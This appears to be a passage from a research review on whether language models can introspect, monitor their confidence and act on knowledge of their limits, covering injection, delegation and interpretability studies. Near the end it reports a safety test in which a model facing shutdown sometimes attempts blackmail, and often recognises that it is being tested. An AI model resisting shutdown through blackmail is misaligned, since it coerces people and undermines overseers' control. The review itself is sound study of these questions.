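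Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task in which agreeing doesn't help the model. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of that token, or answer "none" if nothing was injected. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own words as a clue and no one has to judge a free-form reply.

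| Model | Right token after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy fell below that with random vectors of the same size, so the models weren't just responding to how large the disturbance was. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and they hide some bad failures. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also selected the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the rates would presumably be lower for concepts in general.

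Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. About 3% to 4% of each model's heads, which they call *gate heads*, affect whether the model reports a position. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position it reports. For example, if the researchers combine the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at the third token with the router heads' output from a run with one at the seventh, the model usually answers with the seventh. If they reset the gate heads to their state without an injection, the model tends to answer "none" even though the router heads still carry the position.

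### Could an outsider have answered?

*Privileged access* is information about a system's own states that an observer could not obtain from its inputs and outputs. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass using the input alone. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the model produces its report from a representation of its own processing, such as "that answer was a guess".

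They think access to internal states is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does uses its internal states. A model that labels a film review as negative gets the answer from its activations, but nobody says it is introspecting. Similarly, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size could detect injections reliably without representing anything as a state of its own.

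Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to the neurofeedback experiments of Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, which gave models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. In the reporting version of the task, the model predicted the label of a new sentence. Models did this well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that the models could monitor their activations.

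A model may be able to guess the labels of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour from their content alone, without detecting its own internal states. Similarly, if a patient's pulse was high when she looked at pictures of spiders and low when she looked at pictures of kittens, she could guess which it was for each picture without feeling her pulse, and so could a stranger who saw only the pictures.

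To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction in the activations. The resulting direction was unrelated to morality, but each sentence's activations still had a position along it, so a model that could inspect its own activations could in principle have predicted the new labels. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

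Another part of the original task used the directions along which the activations vary most. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

They got the same result for a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model reports how strongly it holds one of two conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. When the report concerned the true belief, classifiers that saw only two names from each question, and nothing that revealed the conflict, were right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B. The models scored 46% and 48%.

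These results don't prove that the models lacked access. A model might inspect its activations even where the words alone would have been enough to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen after shuffling because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from examples, even for a system that can detect it. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tasks don't demonstrate privileged access, and they allow that a better version might. That seems right, and it means the reporting task provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

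### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the researcher changes the model's activations and leaves the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues object that a correct "yes" may not show that the model recognized the intervention. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual whenever someone had altered its activations, and only then, so a model could pass by detecting only that its state was unusual.

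They separated the two with a condition they call *gaslighting*. Before asking the usual question, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. This made the model's state unusual without directly altering its activations. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it answered "injection" in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of trials with a misleading prompt, and none of the trials with an ordinary prompt and no injection.

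One could argue in Gemma's defense that the misleading prompt did, in a sense, put a concept into its mind, and that it had no way to report this. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered in one version of this test.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "misleading prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
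| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote a misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model was about as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to the injection. But it reported some kind of interference in 78% of trials with an injection, compared with 45% with a misleading prompt and 34% with neither. This is consistent with a system that can detect roughly how strange its state is but not the source of the strangeness. In the version with different wording, Llama scored close to chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen3 32B mostly answered "nothing".

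The test may have been harder than it looks because of where the injections were made. In the version with the different wording, Llama's best results came from injections at layer 2 of 80. This is so early in the model that changing the activations may not differ much from changing the words. But Singh and colleagues also tried many later layers and report only each model's best setting, so later injections evidently didn't help.

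Claude might do better. In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. When asked for their "thoughts", Claude models could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly, so they weren't just confusing the concept with the text. But that experiment had no misleading prompt, and Singh and colleagues did not have the access to Claude's activations that the three-option test requires.

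### How much the defenders claim

The researchers Singh and colleagues criticise can reply that they never claimed the strong kind of introspection. Lindsey calls what he found *functional* introspective awareness, says it fails most of the time, and allows that the mechanisms may be shallow and narrowly specialised. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues explicitly don't claim second-order monitoring. Zou and colleagues go further and reject the contrast between introspection and detecting an anomaly. They count a model as introspecting if it detects an internally caused change and its report depends on that change, doesn't rely on the model's own text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

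Singh and colleagues grant that these authors define their terms functionally, but they object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to conclude more than the experiments support.

The reply works better for some defenders than others. Lindsey's requirement that a model register its state *as* a state comes close to second-order computation, but he admits he has only indirect evidence for it. Zou and colleagues argue that their gate heads help here, because a model that can represent the position of an injection and still answer "none" isn't simply reporting whatever it represents. Their tests with random vectors also count against a crude rule that reacts to the size of an activation. A more elaborate anomaly detector could still pass both tests, and whether that would be introspection depends partly on how the word is defined.

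The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. They agree that a change inside a model can alter what it reports even when the text gives no sign of the change, and neither side claims to have shown that a model represents its own states as such. The experiments support a limited kind of self-knowledge. Some models can report, unreliably, that their processing is unusual. They are worse at saying what is unusual about it, and the open models tested so far can't reliably say whether the cause is in their activations or in the prompt. These experiments test only states that a researcher planted a moment earlier, so they don't show that a model can say why it chose a method or an answer, which is the kind of mistake made in the explanation of 36 + 59.

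Singh and colleagues suggest that the evidence would be stronger if an internal signal meaning "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality, and if researchers could tell it apart from simpler cues such as large activations. The model should also use the signal for something besides answering questions about injections, such as hedging or changing course. For example, a model that detected a planted thought about dust, and then gave dust less weight while diagnosing a patient's cough, would be treating the thought as a fact about its own processing rather than about the patient.

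## Do models that know their limits act on that knowledge?

Singh and colleagues ask for self-knowledge to have a practical use, and a model's knowledge of its own competence is a good place to look for one. A model that can tell which of its answers are probably wrong could withdraw them, ask for help or pass the question to someone else. Researchers don't need to ask the model to describe its thinking to check whether it does.

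### Withdrawing the wrong answers

Cacioli's battery puts 524 questions to each of 20 models, on matters ranging from invented words to which of two decimals is larger. After each answer, the model has to keep it or withdraw it. Cacioli scores these choices with the *withdraw delta*:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, its delta is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A model that withdraws 95% of both its right and wrong answers has a delta of 0, and so does one that withdraws nothing. Delta therefore measures how well a model picks out its errors, not how cautious it is in general. DeepSeek R1 was cautious in general, withdrawing between 91% and 99% of its answers on each of the five main tasks, including many correct ones.

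Five models did the reverse and kept at least 95% of their answers. They may have monitored their answers without acting on the results, or they may not have monitored them at all (see the first section). Almost no model caught its errors on six trick questions, where 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept every answer, and bet that every answer was right.

In a further task of 72 questions, the models had to decide before answering each question whether to answer without help, ask for a hint, or decline. Answering without help earned a full credit if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. Asking for a hint earned half a credit, and declining earned a quarter.

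| Model | Withdraw delta | Questions answered without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4% | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | +10.9% | 36.1% |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand, and that Gemma 27B does the opposite. The scoring suggests a different reading. A hint earns at most half a credit, so asking for one raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right alone is below one half. Sonnet's score of 0.910 matches 65 right answers, six wrong ones and one successful hint. If it had foreseen all six errors and asked for hints, it would have gained at most three credits out of 72, so answering nearly everything was close to its best policy.

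Gemma 27B answered only 26 questions without help. Even if all of those answers were correct and every hint worked, its score could not exceed 0.68. Such frequent requests for help may reflect general caution more than good regulation.

Across the 20 models, the withdraw delta had a correlation of 0.17 with the share of questions answered directly (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). The interval includes both zero and a fairly strong positive correlation. A study of 20 models would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 more than a third of the time, even before allowing for noisy scores like those in the sugar factory. Cacioli therefore relies more on contrasts between individual models.

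The withdraw delta measures how well a model picks out its errors, while the share answered directly measures how willing it is to go without help. Two models can be equally good at spotting their errors even if one asks for help far more often. Testing more models wouldn't fix this mismatch. A fairer test would check whether models ask for hints on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

The deltas can depend on very few errors, because each model answered each question only once. Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of +93.0% on the task that includes comparing numbers. It got only two of the 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy), and it withdrew both wrong answers along with six right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its average delta over the five tasks would have dropped from 39.4% to 29.4%.

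### Do bigger models evaluate better but control no better?

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, claims a clearer separation. It reports that *evaluation*, or assessing the quality of reasoning, improves with model size, while *control*, or adjusting strategy and resisting unjustified pressure, does not. The researchers gave 35 models ambiguous problems, such as medical diagnoses. Each model wrote an analysis, revised it alone, and revised it again after seeing the views of eight other models. The researchers scored these and other abilities from the revisions, using fixed rules and a judge's ratings.

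Their published scores for the two families they use as examples don't fit this description very well.

| Family, in the order they discuss it | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
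| Gemma-4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |

Control scores rise wherever evaluation scores rise, and both drop for the last Gemma model. Across all the models, the four scored abilities correlate at 0.79 to 0.94, and a single factor accounts for 80% of the variation. This could mean that the abilities are closely linked, or only that the judge gives higher marks to well-written answers. Either way, the benchmark is poor evidence that control and evaluation are separate.

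Abtahi and colleagues also found that models rarely revise much unless a prompt triggers it. Five models revised 37% of their claims on average when given a general request to review their analysis, and 96% when given a short checklist with questions such as what the strongest counterargument was. At 96%, the models weren't being very selective about which claims they revised.

### When a mistake costs more

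Cacioli's sample questions attach no cost to keeping a wrong answer, so a model has no particular reason to withdraw one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models such a reason. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged up to 100. A model that has a probability c of being right can expect to earn

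c − (1 − c)λ

by answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. At a penalty of 10 it should be 91% sure, and at 100, 99% sure.

The models went on answering almost every question despite the penalty, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini gave an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions agreed with the rule only 26% of the time.

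Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves to the confidence each model had stated, and every model's score on that exam improved. They take this to mean that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. But every model still scored below zero, which is what it would have scored by abstaining from every question, so the stated confidence was too inaccurate on this exam to improve on abstaining. The models' decisions were inconsistent with their stated confidence, since a model that is 67% confident should not risk 100 points to win one. This shows poor control, but it isn't evidence of good self-knowledge, because the decisions would be inconsistent with the 67% whether or not that figure was accurate.

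*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) seems to point the other way. It finds that a model's stated confidence does predict whether it will abstain, and predicts this better than whether its answer is right. On one set of factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

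The two findings are compatible if confidence affects which questions a model skips and something else determines how many. A student might always skip the questions she feels least sure of, but skip two per exam whether a wrong answer loses her one mark or ten. Stated confidence would then predict a model's next action reasonably well but its correctness poorly.

Models seem to differ widely in how often they escalate decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured each model's implicit threshold, meaning how likely it has to be right before it acts alone instead of escalating. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of a small and a large Qwen3.5 model by 25. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, and sometimes one model overestimated it while another in the same family underestimated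 it. But the paper shows that suitable interventions can correct a badly placed threshold.

### Telling a model where it is weak

Models might fail to act on their limits because they don't know them well enough, which can be tested by giving them the information. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects and counted a subject as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then got 597 two-part tasks whose parts called for different skills. Depending on the version of the test, a model could go ahead, use a tool or defer to someone else. A *confident failure* was a part in a weak subject that the model went ahead with and got wrong.

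| What changed | Share of weak-subject parts that were confident failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 |
| The model saw its own scores | 0.605 |
| The model saw its scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside system used the scores to decide for the model | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores did not significantly change their failures. This is stronger evidence of a control problem than a gap between stated confidence and action would be, because the experimenter gave the models the knowledge instead of assuming they had it. Wang's conclusion that only an outside constraint works goes too far, because the instruction also reduced failures by a statistically significant amount. Some models may not have taken a list of scores as a reason to change what they did.

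The drop in confident failures to 0.143 follows partly from how they are defined. The outside system sends work in the model's weak subjects elsewhere, and work the model doesn't attempt can't count as a confident failure. About 39% of these referrals were unnecessary. How much the system helps depends on how well the helper does the referred work. When the helper solved about half of the referred parts, overall success rose from 37% to 48%, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the paper's headline 76% reduction in failures.

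Its evidence that the models had self-knowledge is weaker. The main measure is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy on ordinary questions. An absolute difference can never be negative, so the positive result Wang reports for every model is weak evidence of overconfidence. The measure also ignores the size of the bets. A more direct test asked models to predict how they would do on questions that combined two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and none was right more than 54% of the time, so their scores gave them good reason to lower their confidence.

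The study has one author and tested only one proprietary frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 0.937 as the highest failure rate without help, but the full results include a model that failed every time.

### Handing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on knowledge of their limits, without asking them to report their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model is shown a teammate's record on similar questions, then either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should delegate those.

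Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could compare its choices in the game with its earlier results. But a model might delegate questions that look hard, such as long ones, without using internal information about whether it can answer them. He therefore measured how closely the choices followed the earlier results after removing the influence of features such as length and topic. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), no model scored above 0.3 on any of the four question sets.

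A model may also have acted sensibly on mistaken confidence. So for the models that report their probabilities, Ackerman measured confidence by how evenly they had spread those probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test. This measure tracked the choices better, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures. The results suggest that many models have a monitoring signal for confidence and make some use of it.

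The models didn't use this knowledge enough to help the team much. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Part of the problem was again the threshold, here for choosing between answering and delegating. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, and some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The same general pattern appeared when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so it wasn't due to misjudging the teammate.

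The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when the question asked for a number, although they were more accurate than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations often contradicted one another when it was free to explain its choices, and unlike the invoice assistant, it also made rather poor choices.

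Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that its answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and then choose another option.

Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a version that said the earlier response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the game. The game adds 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 30/80 = 0.375. The best models achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

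A model could also change its answers by guessing, by choosing something implausible or by answering more erratically. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of these explained the results on either set of questions. According to the interim report, when GPT-4o changed its answer on the factual questions, it picked its earlier second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options.

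Different models did well in the two games, so Ackerman suggests that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. This is plausible, but the games differ in other ways too, and Sternberg's warning about comparing different tasks applies. A low score in the Second Chance Game is also ambiguous. The model may have poor self-knowledge and not know what it would have said, or it may have poor control and know what it would have said but fail to hold it back.

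### Knowing what is hard for language models in general

A student can predict that she will fail a question because she knows her own weaknesses, or because everyone fails questions like that. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to distinguish these two bases for prediction in language models. They define *individuated metacognition* as the ability to assess one's own chances of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to oneself and without trying the question first.

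In one study, 20 models predicted, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then tried to answer them. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were difficult. They differed mainly in how difficult a question had to be before they said no.

If a model's confidence also reflects its particular strengths, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude is confident it can answer and Gemini is not. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models. On one set of factual questions, the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship. This small correlation disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A model's confidence seems to predict other models' performance about as well as its own.

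Maths looked like an exception, because confidence did predict which of two equally accurate models would solve a problem. But this held mainly when one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning and the other hadn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models were often working it out. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they are looking for knowledge that a model has without trying the problem. For control, however, trying first can be a good method. The editor in the second section didn't need to know the effect of her cuts in advance either, as long as she could count the words again afterwards.

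This result also affects how to interpret the Delegate Game. Ackerman controlled for visible features of the questions and, for some models, their estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He didn't control for how hard other language models find each question, so the models may have been delegating questions that are hard for language models generally. That would still help the team and might still depend on an internal signal, but it would be weaker evidence that a model knows anything specific to itself.

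Moran and Whiting's models also produced information that their judgements didn't use. For one model on each of five benchmarks and two models on a sixth, the researchers fitted a simple statistical program to features of the question and of the text the model wrote before giving its yes-or-no judgement, including counts of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted the model's success better than the model's own judgement did, even when the researchers averaged 20 judgements. On legal questions, the program scored 0.788 and the model 0.474, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

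The comparison somewhat favors the program, because it had learned from examples which words go with failure. But it shows that a model's own text can contain a visible monitoring signal that the model doesn't use well.

The main limitation is the yes-or-no format. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer yes, so the test can miss differences that a finer scale would detect, and it can't rule out that models have some private knowledge of their limits. Still, the test found so little of this knowledge in 20 models that it is hard to assume a model's stated confidence is about that model in particular.

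### Stating the right policy and doing something else

In some experiments a model writes down what it should do and then does something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B choose repeatedly among buttons that gave different rewards. Always pressing the button with the best average so far is a mistake, since a rarely pressed button may be better. A standard algorithm avoids this by scoring each button as its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. Suppose the green button has averaged 0.5 over many presses and the blue one 0.4 over two. If their bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5, their scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so the player should press blue.

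The researchers asked Gemma to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even after correct calculations, it chose the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, although an untried one scored higher. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this second figure.)

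Gemma could act on what it knew. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as the ideal algorithm. The failure seems to come from its tendency not to try new buttons, which training with rewards reduced in smaller versions of the model. Gemma 2 is also fairly small and old, so newer models may not have the same weakness.

Gemma's calculations gave the right policy for the buttons, which isn't self-knowledge. The result still matters for self-reports, because a stated policy is partly a forecast of the model's own behaviour, and Gemma usually didn't press the button its policy called for.

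*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure in which a model writes a correct algorithm but doesn't carry it out correctly. It notes that models can get around this by handing the algorithm to an external program, as the invoice assistant did with its sum. Failures like this may come more from the difficulty of carrying out many steps reliably than from choosing the wrong action. If so, a model that knows it is bad at long procedures could compensate by choosing when to hand them over.

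*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looked for a gap between models' beliefs and actions as they moved around simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated a model's beliefs about the state of the world from its reports and activations, and inferred from its behaviour how much it valued each action. Information about the state and the value of actions was often more reliable than the behaviour that should have depended on it. The model reported less uncertainty as it neared a decision, but changes in its beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

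The researchers also gave a model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act. Its action followed that reasoning. Changing its activations while it reasoned had only a limited effect on what it did. The written reasoning therefore influenced these agents' actions, whereas Gemma often worked out the right button in writing and pressed another. The tests could show that a model had the information it needed and acted inconsistently with it, but not what went wrong in any particular case.

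## Do control and self-report share the same machinery inside a model?

When an agent reports the right belief and then acts against it, the part of the model that controls its actions may never have received the information behind the report, or may have received it and mishandled it. Researchers can't tell which happened from behaviour alone, but if they can read and change the model's activations, they can look for any point where control and self-report diverge.

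### Two tests on the same nine models

Lindsey ran both his injection test and his aquariums test on nine Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the best at reporting injections, detecting about 20%, but they did not have the largest gaps between trials where they were told to think about a word and trials where they were told not to. Older models usually had larger gaps.

If one mechanism handled both control and self-report, the two tests should rank the models in roughly the same order. The rankings differ, but this is only weak evidence for two mechanisms. The older models may have been closer to saying the word, and their low detection rates may partly reflect reluctance. Some older Claude models avoid introspective exercises, and versions that Anthropic trained not to refuse did better on them. A model's refusal to describe its state would lower its detection rate but wouldn't prevent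 researchers from measuring its activations.

The two results are also on different scales, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is better at one than at the other. Detection is measured as a share of trials, while control is measured as the difference between two scores for how well the activations match a word. Suppose the average score is 0.10 when the model is told to think about aquariums and 0.06 when it is told not to. If the scores have a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 0.01, someone who sees only the score from one trial could tell which instruction the model received about 98% of the time. With the same gap but a standard deviation of 0.10, they would be right only 58% of the time.

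Reports can be put on this scale too. If half the trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm, its answers classify 60% of trials correctly. The comparison would still be unfair, because the researcher sets the strength of an injected thought, while the strength of the aquarium representation depends on the model. A better experiment would combine the two tests by telling a model not to think about aquariums, asking it afterwards how well it had succeeded, and comparing its answers with its activations over many trials with the same instruction.

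Lindsey also found that injections had the most effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers in two of his self-report tasks, but at an earlier layer in the task where the model reports whether it meant to write a word. He concludes that different kinds of introspection probably use different processes. If so, control might share machinery with one kind of self-report but not another.

### A small part of each activation does most of the work

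The best evidence for shared machinery comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and concerns the J-space, the small set of word-like representations that the Jacobian lens picks out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model named rugby.

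That much is unsurprising, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says. The researchers therefore tested whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept could have the same effect. They computed concept vectors with Lindsey's method, which doesn't use the lens, and split each vector in two. The J-space part was the best approximation they could build from 16 lens directions, and the other part was the remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. If a concept vector is 10 units long, its J-space part is about 2.5 units long and the remainder about 9.7.

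They then scaled both parts to the same size and exchanged each one separately. They did something similar for two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", this time targeting the unspoken first step.

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the five likeliest answers to "think of a sport" and similar requests | Two-step question answered as if the first step had changed |
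|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column is a lenient measure, since an item can be among the five most likely answers without being the one the model gives. The last row tests whether the remainder has an effect by itself. A change outside the J-space might cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-space values, keeping them at their levels from an undisturbed run. The remainder then had almost no effect, so the little influence it had before must have passed mostly through the J-space.

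The model's reports of its thoughts and its silent reasoning therefore depend on the same small part of its activations, the J-space. Some of the unspoken contents are also used for control. Exchanging "repeat" and "switch" reversed a choice, and instructions to imagine something changed the J-space while hardly affecting the rest of the activations. But a model can evidently also use information outside the part that instructions and reports reach. A sentence in the past tense moved a measure of tense outside the J-space by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

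Removing J-space contents can also change both what a model says and what it does. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Normally, the model says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The drop in mentions is partly a direct result of the removal, because removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to say "fake". The increase in blackmail is more informative, although the model may have acted differently because of what it had just written.

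The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that seemed to move J-space contents from one token to another most selectively, and switched them off. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. This comes closer to identifying a mechanism than the swaps do. However, they tested the effect on reports of injected thoughts and descriptions of experience, but not on control. Repeating the aquariums experiment with these heads switched off would show whether control also depends on them.

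Many other abilities also depend on the J-space, which is a problem for treating it as a special link between control and self-report. When the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 got worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, falling below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Removing the directions from a narrower band of layers made the model describe its own stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language, but it had the same effect when the model described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore looks more like a general resource than machinery for self-knowledge.

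The swaps put false information into the model, and both control and self-report go wrong as a result. This shows that the two use the same information. It leaves open how much machinery they share after that, because separate mechanisms that used the same false information would also both go wrong.

### Saying French while writing Spanish

Another experiment shows that a model can misreport a passage's language and still continue the passage in that language. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage without naming the language, then swapped the lens directions for Spanish and French while the model read the accompanying question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta.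 But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was naming the language or just continuing the text, but only naming the language depended on it. So a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting words such as "damn", which appear when a model has been told not to think of something.

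Continuing a text in its own language is automatic, like adding 36 and 59, so a model that says "French" while writing Spanish is less like the invoice assistant than it looks. The tasks closest to control required the model to do something new with the language, and the model got these wrong along with the report. The experiment therefore separates report from automatic processing but not from flexible reasoning.

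Counting characters gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width must track each line's length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model can apparently bring the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

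The J-space seems to hold the results of steps more than how the model carried them out. When Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in turn, and swapping 21 or 42 for another number changes the answer accordingly. Swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen elsewhere. A model like this might truthfully report that it got 21 and then doubled it, but still have to guess how it got 21. That would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it carried the 1, although nobody has traced that explanation with the lens.

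The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks is partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that only flexible tasks need it. They also say they can't predict in advance which tasks will need it. For example, answering "yes" when asked whether a Spanish passage contains a sentence in another language sounds like a report, but exchanging Spanish for French did not affect the model's answer, so one can't assume that every verbal answer comes from the J-space.

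### Naming a country and avoiding it

The main evidence for separation comes from the sentence about croissants and the Louvre, where the model must either name the implied country or avoid naming it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for that country either early in the J-space layers (38% to 54% of the way through the model) or late (75% to 92%).

| Direction removed | Naming France | Avoiding France |
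|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost unchanged | Fails about five times as often |
| Late | Gets worse | Succeeds even more often |

The late result is close to trivial, although the two removals together look like a double dissociation because each impairs one task and not the other. In the late layers, the direction mostly encodes that the model is about to say the word. Removing it stops the model from saying "France" whether or not "France" is the right answer, so it impairs naming and improves avoidance, as any block on saying the word would.

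The early result is more interesting, though its fivefold increase starts from a low level because the researchers kept only items on which the model usually succeeded. That selection, or any disturbance to the model, could explain some of the increase, but removing a similar concept had a much smaller effect, which counts against this. The researchers conclude that the model uses the early representation of France for suppression.

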